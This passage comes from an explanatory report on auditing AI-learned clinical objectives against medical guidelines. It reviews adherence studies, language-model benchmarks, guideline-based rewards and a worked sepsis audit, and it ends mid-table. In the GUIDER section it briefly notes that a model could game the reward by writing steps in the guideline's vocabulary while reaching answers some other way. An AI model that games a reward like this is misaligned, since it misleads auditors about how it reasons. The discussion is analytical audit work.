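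Measured adherence also depends on what researchers count. Bahns, Scheffler and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy*, reviewed 53 reports and found that some counted the share of therapists who followed the guideline, while others counted the share of patients or of actions. Some required every recommended action, while others accepted 75 or 80 percent. If a therapist carries out eight of ten recommended actions for every patient, adherence is 80 percent when researchers count actions, 100 percent when they count patients who received at least 75 percent of the actions, and 0 percent when they count patients who received them all. Bahns and colleagues found no evidence to support any of the cut-offs.

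Most of the physiotherapy reports relied on self-report, and practitioners overstate their own adherence by about 27 percent, according to research that Bahns and colleagues cite. None of the reports used direct observation, which many researchers consider the best method. But practitioners may follow guidelines more closely when someone is watching, so the African figures, which come from observation, could be somewhat too high.

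Medical records usually understate the care given, because staff don't write everything down. McGlynn and colleagues cite a comparison in which records gave scores 5 percentage points lower than written test cases and 10 points lower than standardised patients, people trained to act out an illness. The actors also made mistakes. In about two-thirds of the disagreements between their reports and audio recordings, an actor reported care that the recording did not confirm.

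Records can have very large gaps for particular treatments. Among the elderly Americans in the survey, 15 percent had a flu vaccination noted in any of their charts, but 85 percent said they had received one. Some may have misremembered, and others may have been vaccinated somewhere that kept no chart. IRL software that learned from the charts alone could infer that doctors cared little about vaccinating the elderly. An auditor who measured adherence from the same charts would reach the same wrong conclusion, and the two results would appear to confirm each other.

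Experts who read the same records notice different things. Hatsek, Hochberg and colleagues (2024), in *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance*, asked three clinicians to comment on how well the treatment of ten diabetes patients followed a guideline. Individually, the clinicians made 75, 60 and 55 percent of all the valid comments that they and a computer program produced. Most of their comments were correct, so they erred mainly by omission. An auditor who relies on one reviewer may therefore miss many departures from the guideline.

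### Why practitioners depart from guidelines

Some departures come from ignorance or forgetting. Hatsek and colleagues cite a study of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, in which clinicians proposed 41 to 49 percent of the recommended actions without software help and 93 percent when software listed the recommendations first. Training doesn't always improve adherence. In a Latin American study that Atsali and colleagues describe, adherence to three steps against bleeding was 46 percent at the local level and 3 percent at the regional level, where all staff had been trained.

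Some practitioners who depart from a guideline disagree with its advice. In England, 41 percent of hospital trusts diagnosed diabetes in pregnancy using criteria that differed from the national guideline's. Runciman and colleagues found that Australian providers used recommended tools for estimating a patient's risk at 1 percent of eligible encounters, and they acknowledge the argument that experienced practitioners don't need these tools.

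A shortage of drugs, staff or time can also prevent people from doing what they want. In a Ugandan project that Atsali and colleagues review, supervisors regularly visited 28 rural health facilities, and the availability of oxytocin, the usual drug against bleeding after birth, rose from 57 to 82 percent. Suppose staff always gave oxytocin when they had it, and an analyst had only the records of births. Under the Boltzmann formula, with β at 0.3 as in the earlier example, giving the drug 57 percent of the time implies that staff value giving it 0.9 points more than withholding it. At 82 percent, the difference is 5.1 points. Staff would appear to value giving the drug more than five times as much after the visits, although only the supply had changed.

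Patients' wishes matter as well. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, gives the example of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that some patients refuse because they want to avoid side effects. A general threshold for prescribing them can't reflect each patient's preferences. *Barriers to “appropriate care” in general practice*, a response to the Australian survey, says that efforts to improve care should not restrict patients' choices.

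Finally, a doctor may have a good clinical reason for not following a guideline. Beta-blockers, for instance, are a standard treatment after a heart attack but can be dangerous for someone with asthma.

As with overrides of software's advice, a departure from a guideline shows what the doctor values if the doctor disagreed with the guideline, but not if a shortage caused it. A departure made for a clinical reason can also show what the doctor values, if the software has the relevant facts about the patient. When a patient refuses the recommended care, the departure reflects the patient's values, and software that attributes them to the doctor will infer the wrong objective for the doctor.

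### How many departures are justified

Runciman and colleagues tried to remove justified departures before calculating adherence. Of 270,052 possible pairings of an encounter with an indicator, a computer program excluded 84,937, such as mammograms for men. Nurses excluded another 149,542, some because the advice was irrelevant at that visit and some because the patient had an allergy or another reason to avoid the treatment, leaving 13 percent of the original pairings.

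The result therefore depends heavily on what the nurses excluded, and they did not always agree with their trainer. Their kappa was 0.58 for whether an indicator applied and 0.50 for whether the care met it. The nurses could also excuse only what they could see in the records, so a patient's refusal of a drug would have counted as a failure if the doctor did not write it down.

Neither adult survey reports what share of the remaining departures had a good reason. If the share was 30 percent in Australia, then of every 100 eligible encounters, 57 followed the advice, 13 departed from it with good reason and 30 departed from it without one. Adherence among the 87 encounters where the advice applied would be about 66 percent instead of 57. Studies of cancer care help little in estimating the true share, because Ismaila and colleagues found that some reported the reasons for departures poorly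 and others attributed departures to missing documentation.

Outcomes suggest, indirectly, that some departures from guidelines are sensible for very old patients. Ismaila and colleagues describe a study of 159 people aged 80 or over with head and neck cancer, of whom 41 percent received treatment that differed from the guideline. Two-year survival was 62 percent in one group and 66 percent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a study of people in their eighties with rectal cancer, 66 percent of those who received the recommended treatment had complications, compared with 34 percent of those who did not. These studies are small and their patients are unusual, but they cover people whom trials often leave out. A method that discards unusual decisions before learning, as the Harvard researchers' pruning did, would tend to discard doctors' adjustments for these patients.

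### Whether patients do better when doctors follow guidelines

If adherence improved patients' outcomes, that would be a reason to treat guidelines as a reference standard. Ismaila and colleagues pooled 33 cancer studies and found that patients whose treatment followed the guideline died at 64 percent of the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.70).

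This is a large difference, but Ismaila and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low. Nearly all the studies looked back at existing records, and doctors often withhold surgery or chemotherapy from patients who are too frail. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Of 100 patients, 80 are robust and have a 10 percent risk of death, while 20 are frail and have a 40 percent risk. The recommended treatment has no effect. Doctors give it to 80 percent of the robust patients and 20 percent of the frail ones.

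| | Robust | Frail | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 64 | 4 | 8 | 12% |
| Other treatment | 16 | 16 | 8 | 25% |

The treatment appears to halve the risk of death. Ismaila and colleagues used results adjusted for age, cancer stage, other illnesses and similar factors wherever they could, which should remove some of the bias. But doctors can see frailty that a cancer registry doesn't record. Tan and colleagues' test of their sepsis policy had the same weakness.

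Studies that compare all patients before and after a guideline appears are less open to this problem, because they don't sort patients by the treatment they received. Ismaila and colleagues list three that give figures for overall survival. The hazard ratios were 0.75, 0.89 and 0.94, all closer to 1 than the pooled result, and only the first was clearly different from 1. These figures could overstate the benefit of following a guideline, because cancer care improves over time for other reasons, or understate it, because many doctors don't change their practice when a guideline appears.

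The effect also varies between settings. Ismaila and colleagues calculate that the hazard ratio in a new study could plausibly fall between 0.24 and 1.04.

Guidelines probably help cancer patients on average, but that doesn't show that any one recommendation is right. The intensive-care guidelines that recommended tight blood-sugar control, for example, may well have helped patients overall despite that harmful advice. An auditor checking a blood-sugar target that an AI has learned needs to know about that specific recommendation, not the guideline's average effect.

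### What adherence implies for an audit

An auditor checking whether a method recovered doctors' aims can compare three explanations for a match with a guideline. The method may be sound, meaning here that it infers the direction of doctors' aims correctly 90 percent of the time. It may be useless, meaning that it is right half the time. Or the analyst may have built the guideline into it, so that it always matches. The table shows how often each kind of method would match a recommendation with two possible answers.

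| Chance that doctors pursue the recommendation | Sound method | Useless method | Guideline built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 86% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 54% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 26% | 50% | 100% |

When doctors almost certainly follow a recommendation, a match between it and the AI-inferred values is evidence that the inference method is sound rather than useless. When the chance that they follow it is near one half, a match barely distinguishes the two. When they probably don't follow it, a match halves the odds that the method is sound rather than useless, and is nearly four times as likely if the guideline was built into the method as it is if the method is sound. Three independent matches of this last kind would raise an auditor's probability that the guideline was built in, rather than that the method is sound, from 5 to 75 percent. A mismatch would be more reassuring, because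 a method with the guideline built in could not have produced it.

The chance in the first column differs from the adherence rate. Doctors who give a drug to 70 percent of eligible patients probably want to give it and have reasons for the exceptions, while those who counsel 18 percent of patients may value counselling but lack the time. The auditor has to combine the rate with what is known about the reasons for it. Interviews or stock records may be more useful for finding those reasons than further treatment records.

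When doctors follow a guideline closely, a match is likely, but they may follow it closely because the guideline shaped their behaviour. In that case, as the calculation for copying showed, the match adds little to the evidence that the aim is good for patients. Weisenthal makes a similar point about software that imitates clinicians, which reflects evidence only where the clinicians used it. The auditor can check whether doctors already acted this way before the guideline appeared. If they did, they didn't copy it, although the panel may have copied them.

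### Drivers and speed limits

Driving software that learns from people faces the same problem, because drivers often exceed the speed limit. Suppose the limit on a road is 50 kilometres per hour and most drivers do 57 when nothing is in their way. Software that imitates them will also do 57, and IRL will infer that they prefer about 57. An auditor who compares this with the limit will find a conflict, but the inference is correct. If the software instead reports a preference for exactly 50, the auditor should ask whether an engineer entered the limit by hand.

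Traffic on a congested road may hold everyone to 30. Adherence is then perfect, but the records don't show whether any driver cares about the limit. Near a speed camera, drivers may slow to 50 to avoid a fine. Software that doesn't account for the camera could infer that they prefer 50 there, and wrongly predict that they will keep to it after the camera is removed.

Unlike a guideline, a speed limit determines what is legal, so an auditor who asks only whether the software would obey the law can treat the limit as correct. But the auditor can't tell from the limit or the drivers' habits whether 50 is the safest speed for that road.

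An auditor can learn more about how a speed limit affects drivers when the limit changes but the road does not. If drivers speed up from 57 to 75 as the limit rises from 50 to 70, they are responding to the limit even though they break it. If they stay at 57, they are probably choosing a speed to suit the road. Similarly, an auditor can test whether hospital clinicians respond to a guideline when a panel changes a recommended target while the patients and drugs stay much the same.

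## Experiments that test language models against guidelines

An auditor can test how a language model responds to a change in a guideline without waiting for a panel to make one. The auditor describes the same patient twice, supplies a different guideline each time and compares the answers.

In audits of hospital records, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) software produces a reward function that an auditor can inspect, but researchers testing language models usually score only the answers, which are indirect evidence of priorities. A model may recommend a statin because its training gave weight to preventing heart attacks, or because it is reproducing a sentence from a textbook. The scores still help explain what agreement with a guideline measures, because researchers can change the guideline, the model or the grader separately and see how agreement changes.

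### A reference work turned into 3,200 cases

BMJ Best Practice is a reference work for doctors. Each article, called a monograph, covers one condition and draws on guidelines and research, with expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or unclear. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used 436 monographs to test Gemini, Google's family of language models. Most of the researchers work at Google.

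A Gemini model converted each monograph's treatment advice into a decision tree that branched on severity, other illnesses and response to earlier treatment. It also listed the diagnoses, tests and complications in the text. It then invented patients to fit each branch or item and wrote a reference answer for each. Automated checks compared the cases with the monograph and rejected those that did not fit. The researchers drew 3,200 cases from the 32,621 that passed, with 800 each on distinguishing similar conditions, choosing tests, choosing treatments and handling complications.

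Another Gemini model graded the answers. A 4 means the answer matches the reference or is clinically equivalent, a 3 is a minor deviation, a 2 is a moderate deviation, and a 1 is a dangerous error. Adherence is the share of answers that score 4. The table shows how adherence varied for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the seven models tested.

| What the model received | Adherence |
|---|---|
| The case alone | 83.1% |
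| The case and web search results | 83.4% |
| The case and the full monograph | 92.4% |
| The case and the relevant extract from the monograph | 96.2% |

The same model produced all four results, so the 13-point rise came from the text it received, not from a change in its training. Agreement with a guideline therefore depends heavily on whether the model is given the guideline.

A model can also disagree with a guideline for a superficial reason, such as misapplying a rule. One invented patient has a trapped nerve in the lower back and a weak foot, and the monograph calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given the short extract, but when given the full monograph it usually postponed the scan, misapplying a rule about uncomplicated back pain. An auditor who inferred priorities from these answers might conclude that the model prioritized finding nerve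 damage when given the extract and avoiding unnecessary scans when given the full monograph.

The scores also don't distinguish well-supported advice from weakly supported advice. The treatment records have fields for a treatment's priority, rationale and dose, but none for certainty of evidence. Advice based on an expert's opinion therefore counts as much as advice based on several large trials. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians, has the same problem. Each criterion may come from research or only from expert opinion, and a high score doesn't show which.

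### How well the grader was calibrated

Physicians rated 200 AI-written plans, and the researchers adjusted the grader's instructions to fit those ratings. The grader then agreed with the physicians on 178 plans, or 89 percent. Since the physicians considered 158 of the plans acceptable, chance alone would produce agreement on about 66 percent, so kappa is 0.67.

Even that figure is probably too high. The researchers measured agreement on the same 200 plans they had used to adjust the instructions. The physicians also saw an earlier automated rating before giving their own, which could have influenced them.

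The grader was better at recognising good plans than bad ones. It accepted 150 of the 158 plans that the physicians accepted, but also 13 of the 42 that they faulted. The physicians judged only one plan dangerous, so the calibration provides almost no information about how reliably the grader catches dangerous advice. When the researchers ran the grader again, it gave the same rating 98.5 percent of the time, but a grader can repeat its mistakes. Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, which Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge could bias the results.

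### Doctors with AI help

In a further experiment, nine primary care physicians handled 200 cases, with one physician per case. The physician wrote a plan, using any reference works except AI, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan. Adherence rose from 50.5 to 70.0 percent overall. The largest gain was on specialist cases, where adherence doubled from 30.2 to 60.4 percent. The grader rated the final plan higher than the first in 51 cases and lower in six.

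The grader's errors affect the size of the measured gain. Under Rogan and Gladen's correction for imperfect tests, the grader's 50.5 percent becomes about 31 percent by the physicians' standard, and its 70.0 percent becomes about 61 percent. Both scores fall, but the gain grows from 19.5 to about 30 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the grader makes errors as often on doctors' plans as on AI-written ones, which the researchers didn't test.

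Some of the improvement may come from more thorough note-writing. One case describes a woman with signs of an underactive thyroid. Her physician ordered thyroid tests and planned to wait for the results before prescribing hormones, as the reference answer required. The grader still marked the plan as a minor deviation because it did not separately list one blood test, free T4. The AI's recommendation included that test but also advised starting the hormone immediately, which was a deviation. The physician added the test, kept the original decision to wait despite the AI's advice, and received a 4.

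Bergamaschi and colleagues point out that doctors write short notes and spread tests over several visits, while a language model can easily list every possible test. Their grading penalises omissions more than extra tests. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who revised their plans without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the case.

The experiment can't show whether higher adherence helps patients, because the patients were invented. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a different AI system in primary care, where treatment plans improved but treatment failure within 14 days did not fall by a statistically significant amount. That result is a reason not to assume that better-rated plans lead to better health, though it doesn't rule out a benefit.

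### One patient with two correct answers

BMJ Best Practice has separate American and international editions of some monographs. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared these editions on 82 topics and wrote 731 pairs of cases. In each pair, the same patient appears once in the United States and once elsewhere.

One of these patients is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her score on QRISK3, a British risk calculator, is 4.5 percent, meaning that about 45 in 1,000 people like her would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The American edition recommends a statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The international edition, following British guidance, recommends routinely offering one only at a risk of 10 percent or more. A model that prescribes the statin is correct under the American edition and wrong under the international one.

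The editions may differ in their value judgments even if they agree on the facts. Suppose a statin prevents a quarter of these heart attacks and strokes, so that treating 100 such women for ten years would spare about one of them a heart attack or stroke. Two panels could both accept that estimate and still disagree about whether the benefit justifies the cost, the side effects and a decade of tablets. An audit of a learned objective is meant to examine such value judgments, so an auditor who picks one edition has already taken a side on the question being audited.

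If each of these questions has a single right answer, at most one edition can be right where they differ, so q, the probability that a recommendation is right, averages at most 0.5 across the two. With only two possible answers, a match with a randomly chosen edition then shouldn't raise an auditor's confidence. If the right answer instead depends on local costs and preferences, the auditor has to decide which patients and health system the objective should serve before choosing a guideline.

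The models tended towards the American answers even though each case stated the patient's country. Without guideline text, adherence averaged about 69 percent on the American cases and 58 percent on the international ones. Some answers used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but applied American thresholds. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the models learned more about American practice, which could explain the pattern without a preference for American medical priorities.

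Adherence rose to 82.4 percent on the American cases and 77.0 percent on the international ones when the models received the matching edition, but fell below the no-guideline level when they received the wrong one. A developer could therefore make the same model pass or fail an audit by changing the edition supplied. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect wealthy countries, so practice in poorer countries could differ more.

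### When recommendations change

A guideline can conflict with its own earlier edition as well as with another country's. In 2025, American cardiologists lowered the ten-year cardiovascular risk at which they recommend drugs for mildly raised blood pressure from 10 to 7.5 percent. Bergamaschi and colleagues described a hypothetical 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4 percent, who should change his diet and habits under the old rule and also take a drug under the new one. Across 630 cases built around such updates, the models' adherence to current advice averaged 70.9 percent. Web search raised the average by 4.6 percentage points, and providing the updated monograph raised it by 15.0.

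*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know which advice applied at which time. Its 721 multiple-choice questions cover recommendations that changed between successive editions of guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". The 14 models tested chose the current recommendation on 45 to 71 percent of questions and the outdated one on 8 to 27 percent.

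When the question named the older guideline's year, which made the outdated recommendation the right answer, the models were only 25 to 54 percent as accurate as they were on current advice. Guan and colleagues also asked about each pair of old and new recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that answered correctly would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. OpenAI's GPT-5 did this for 3.6 percent of the pairs, and for 78 percent its answers changed back and forth with no clear pattern.

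One search tool raised GPT-5's accuracy on older guidelines by 14 points, while another lowered its accuracy on current ones by 3 points. In one failure, the software found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents that may have conflicted with it. An auditor who needs the advice that applied in 2008 should therefore look it up in the guideline rather than ask a language model to recall it.

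A model given the right document may not apply all of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) identified 1,709 changed recommendations in the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had assembled. They tested models under three conditions, providing the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline in the first, only the old recommendation in the second, and neither in the third. The main results come from the first condition, in which models had to write the updated recommendation.

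A second language model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision.

| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included every important part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Two physicians rated 300 of the answers and found an even larger gap. In their ratings, 92.3 percent of the answers reflected the change and 52.0 percent included every important part. Of the 144 incomplete answers, they judged 61 clinically incorrect and 83 acceptable.

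Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which asked for a direct and concise recommendation. A model that follows them will leave things out, and models were less likely to reproduce longer recommendations in full. Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over the old advice. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the share that included every important part hardly changed.

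Outdated content was most common when a panel had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation. It appeared in 10.7 percent of those answers, compared with 3.0 percent when the panel had added something new. If a panel downgrades "we recommend" to "we suggest", a model's summary may keep the firmer wording. An auditor who relied on that summary would treat a departure from the advice as more serious than the panel does.

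### Can a model tell which rules are well supported?

An auditor with hundreds of recommendations to check might ask a language model to sort them by strength of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 publicly downloadable models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study used 45,134 short medical claims, of which 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low.

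Tayebi Arasteh asked each model for a grade, and also trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the model's internal activity, the numbers that the model computes while processing a claim.

The results for the classifier use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a given grade, this is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random claim with that grade than to a random claim without it. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect classifier gives 100. The median model's AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 71.8 percent, so its internal activity contained some information about the grade.

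Most of that information came from the wording of the claims. The classifiers also failed to transfer to new topics or to claims graded under a different system. The smallest model gave the best result, 75.7 percent. If the classifiers were detecting medical knowledge, larger models would probably have done better, since they usually have more of it.

The models' stated grades were no better than guesses. The median model was right 22.2 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking one of the four grades at random. Adding eight worked examples to the question didn't help. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the actual ones (−0.034). Six of the models could not give usable grades without examples, and Tayebi Arasteh left them out of that comparison.

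The classifier chose the right grade 47 percent of the time in the median model. A program that always answered "low" would have done slightly better, at 48.5 percent, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded low. AUROC is a fairer measure here because always giving the same answer scores only 50 percent.

The grades are also a weak standard. About 96 percent of the graded claims come from a database of single trials, where the grades depend on an automated score for risk of bias. A sentence reporting a trial's result rarely reveals how well the investigators ran it, so the models may have had no way to work out the grade. They might do better with well-known guideline recommendations, and larger models might do better still. But this experiment gives an auditor no grounds for relying on such models to identify which rules are well supported, and the panel's own grade is a safer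 source despite its faults.

### Rewarding a model for following guidelines

Developers can also train a model to agree with guidelines. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, present a method called GUIDER. For each patient, the model writes a series of steps, such as checking the stage of a cancer and then whether the patient can tolerate a drug, followed by a final answer. The reward during training is

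R = A + 0.2 × A × G,

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and G measures how closely the steps follow the guideline. If G is 0.5, a correct answer earns 1.1 points. A wrong answer earns nothing, however faithful its steps.

To calculate G, the same model also learns to reproduce the guideline's path for each training case, and then writes four candidate paths. G depends on the number of words the model's own steps share with these candidates, divided by the number of different words in both. Candidates that cover more of the guideline's path get more weight. Bhatt and Zitnik use several candidates because different paths can be valid. For example, British and Brazilian guidelines reach the same advice about a blood test for heart damage through different steps.

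They trained Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, mostly on cancer guidelines, and tested it on new cases from the same benchmark.

| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Examples of correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Examples of correct answers and guideline steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same examples, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
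| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on examples of guideline steps raised adherence by 18 points compared with training on answers alone, but lowered accuracy by 14. A model can therefore get better at writing out a guideline's reasoning but reach its conclusions less often. GUIDER improved both measures and outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence. On three benchmarks outside the training data, however, GUIDER did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one and worse on two. Its advantage on the cancer cases probably comes largely from training on the same kind of guideline.

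High adherence after this training shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model's priorities are good for patients, because the developers chose the guideline as the target. The accuracy column doesn't provide a separate check because the correct answers also come from guidelines. In the formula for copying, c is close to 1, so a match gives the auditor little more than q. *The Alignment Auditor* avoided this problem because it tested only whether the audit recovered the training target.

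The reward doesn't test whether the written steps led to the answer, so a model could earn it by writing steps in the guideline's vocabulary and reaching the answer some other way. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that counting shared words can also miss steps that mean the same thing in different terms, and that their model could fluently give outdated recommendations. If a panel later reversed its advice, a model trained on the old edition would still pass an audit against that edition.

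There are still good reasons to reward the steps as well as the result. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) built simulated clinics in which a model could ask for information before choosing an action, with a small penalty for each question. Rewarding only the outcome often raised the average score but led the model to ask too few questions and fail on rare, dangerous cases. In the diagnostic task, extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty improved results, although the test set contained only two high-risk cases.

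Murphy and Saenz could reward a step for being useful because they knew each simulated patient's true condition and could calculate the best sequence of questions. GUIDER rewards a step for resembling a guideline, whether or not the step helps the patient.

An auditor can learn more from recommendations that the developers left out of training, provided that those recommendations rest on different evidence. But a general-purpose model's earlier training data probably included many guidelines from the web, so leaving one out of the final stage of training doesn't make it new to the model. Recommendations published after the model's training ended avoid this problem. If the model's answers already matched a change that a panel made later because of a new trial, the model could not have copied it.

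## A worked audit of an objective learned from intensive care

Dates, copying and strength of evidence matter in the same way when an auditor checks an objective learned from hospital records. The learned objective in this example is fictional, but the recommendations, grades and trials are real.

Suppose a hospital applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to its 2017 to 2019 records of adults with septic shock, in which sepsis causes the circulation to fail. The resulting reward function has four elements: a preferred blood pressure, a preferred volume of early fluid, a reward for lowering lactate, and a preferred point at which to add the drug vasopressin. Before the hospital uses the reward function in software that advises doctors, an auditor checks it against the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's guideline.

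### Fixing the questions in advance

The auditor first decides what the audit should establish, which here is whether each element is good for patients. The reference standard is therefore the current edition, from 2026, together with any trials published since. The auditor also needs the 2016 edition, which was in force when the doctors treated these patients, to see what the doctors might have copied and to check whether the software recovered their aims. Real projects can involve more editions. Tan and colleagues used records from 2008 to 2019, which span the 2008, 2012 and 2016 editions.

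The 2026 advice below comes from SCCM. The 2016 advice comes from two accounts of that edition, *Acute Kidney Injury During Sepsis* and *23rd International Symposium on Infections in the Critically Ill Patient*. Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor.

| Element | 2016 edition | 2026 edition | Strength and certainty in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure (MAP) | Reach 65 | Aim at first for 65 rather than higher | Strong, moderate |
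| Early fluid | At least 30 mL per kg of body weight | At least 30 mL/kg in the first three hours | Conditional, low |
| Lactate | Bring it down to normal | Measure it repeatedly to guide treatment | Conditional, low |
| Vasopressin | Add it to raise MAP or to reduce norepinephrine | Add it when norepinephrine doses are escalating | Conditional, moderate |

Next, the auditor turns each recommendation into a choice between two treatment options, because the numbers in a reward function can change without changing which treatment is best.

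1. A patient on norepinephrine has a MAP of 67. Should staff raise the dose to reach 80–85? Under the 2026 edition, no.
2. A patient has received 20 mL/kg of fluid in two hours and still has low blood pressure. Should staff continue to 30 mL/kg before relying on vasopressors? Yes.
3. After 30 mL/kg, a patient's blood pressure and skin circulation are normal, but lactate is still 3 millimoles per litre. Should staff keep giving fluid until lactate is normal? No, according to a remark attached to the lactate recommendation.
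4. A patient has a MAP of 65 on a steady norepinephrine dose of 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). Should staff add vasopressin? The recommendation covers only escalating doses, so the auditor records "not yet" as the implied answer.

Before looking at the learned objective, the auditor writes these answers down and decides not to dismiss any conflict as an artefact of the method. The fictional objective favours the answers no, yes, yes and yes, which makes two matches and two mismatches.

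At the same stage, the auditor also sets the three probabilities used in the match formula. The probability that an element is right if nobody copied it, p, is between 0.6 and 0.8 for every element. The auditor chooses separate ranges for q, the probability that the recommended answer is right, and c, the probability that the element copies the guideline.

### Two matches of very different value

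The evidence on blood pressure comes from trials that tested the same choice. In SEPSISPAM, which Prescott and colleagues summarise, doctors aimed for a MAP of 65–70 in one group and 80–85 in the other. Mortality was similar, and the higher target caused more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In OPTPRESS, more patients died with the higher target. The main reason for doubt is that the higher target reduced the need for dialysis by 10.5 percentage points among SEPSISPAM patients with long-standing high blood pressure. The auditor therefore puts q between 0.90 and 0.97.

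Doctors probably copied the number from the guideline. *Lessons from the similarities and differences in fluid resuscitation* records that the 2012 edition already gave 65 as the minimum, so doctors in 2017 had had years to learn it. But some may have settled on 65 from experience, so the auditor puts c between 0.3 and 0.8.

With these ranges, confidence after the match is between 0.90 and 0.98. Most of it comes from the trials. If q is 0.90, an auditor who ignored the software would already be 0.90 confident, and the match raises that to 0.95 at most. The advice to aim for 60–65 in patients aged 65 or over would need its own test and a wider range for q, because its certainty is low.

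The evidence for the fluid recommendation is much weaker, although the match would look just as good on a checklist. Prescott and colleagues report that no prospective study has compared different initial volumes. The 30 mL/kg figure comes from observational research, including a study of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received about 4 litres died less often than those who received about 1.6 or 6.1 litres. Confounding could explain much of that pattern.

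Guidelines also disagree with each other. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests "at least" 30 mL/kg, while a guideline from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, which co-sponsors the Campaign, suggests "up to" 30. A learned preference for 25 or 35 mL/kg would match one guideline and conflict with the other.

The large ARISE FLUIDS trial appeared in June 2026, about three months after the guideline. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock to restricted fluid with early vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Patients in both groups had already received a median of 1.5 litres. Over the next six hours, the restricted group received a median of 0.5 litres and the other group 1.5 litres. For someone weighing 80 kilograms, the totals are very roughly 25 mL/kg and 38 mL/kg.

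Both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was −2.7 to 2.7 days. Fluid in the lungs was recorded as an adverse event in 0.6 percent of the restricted group and 5.0 percent of the other group. The trial changed fluid volume and vasopressor timing together, so it can't isolate the effect of either, but it doesn't support the view that more fluid is better. The auditor puts q between 0.4 and 0.7.

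Copying is also more likely than for blood pressure. The 2016 panel made a strong recommendation despite low-quality evidence, according to *Challenging the One-hour Sepsis Bundle*, and *Acute Kidney Injury During Sepsis* notes that the advice became a criterion for judging hospitals. The 2021 panel weakened the recommendation without new trials of initial volume. With c between 0.6 and 0.9, the auditor's confidence ranges from 0.42 to 0.74 before the comparison and from 0.41 to 0.76 after it, so the match is almost no evidence that the fluid preference is good for patients.

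### Lactate and the change of edition

The lactate element would have passed an audit against the 2016 edition, but it conflicts with the 2026 one. The current panel still suggests measuring lactate repeatedly. But it says doctors should tailor fluids to the patient after the first dose instead of continuing until lactate is normal, because the extra fluid may cause harm. Lactate can also stay high for reasons that fluid won't fix. For example, epinephrine, another vasopressor, raises it directly.

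Trials offer some indirect support for the change. Prescott and colleagues pooled two trials that compared treatment guided by lactate with treatment guided by capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to a pressed fingertip. The risk of death within 28 days was 18 percent lower with capillary refill (confidence interval 35 percent lower to 4 percent higher). In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, a later trial of 1,467 patients, a treatment plan based on capillary refill did better than usual care on a combined measure of death, time on life support and time in hospital.

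Neither result directly tests whether to give more fluid to a patient whose only abnormal sign is lactate, so the auditor puts q between 0.7 and 0.9. The remark did not exist when the doctors treated these patients, so c is zero. The mismatch lowers the auditor's confidence from 0.6–0.8 to 0.14–0.63. Even the starting range may be too high, since the doctors could have copied the goal of a normal lactate from the 2016 edition. The hospital should not let its software recommend fluid based on lactate alone unless better evidence appears.

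### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

The fictional objective favours adding vasopressin at a steady norepinephrine dose of 0.2 µg/kg/min. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a real project, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), which used reinforcement learning to find the best time to add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. They trained the software on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested the resulting rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

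| In the 227 hospitals | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
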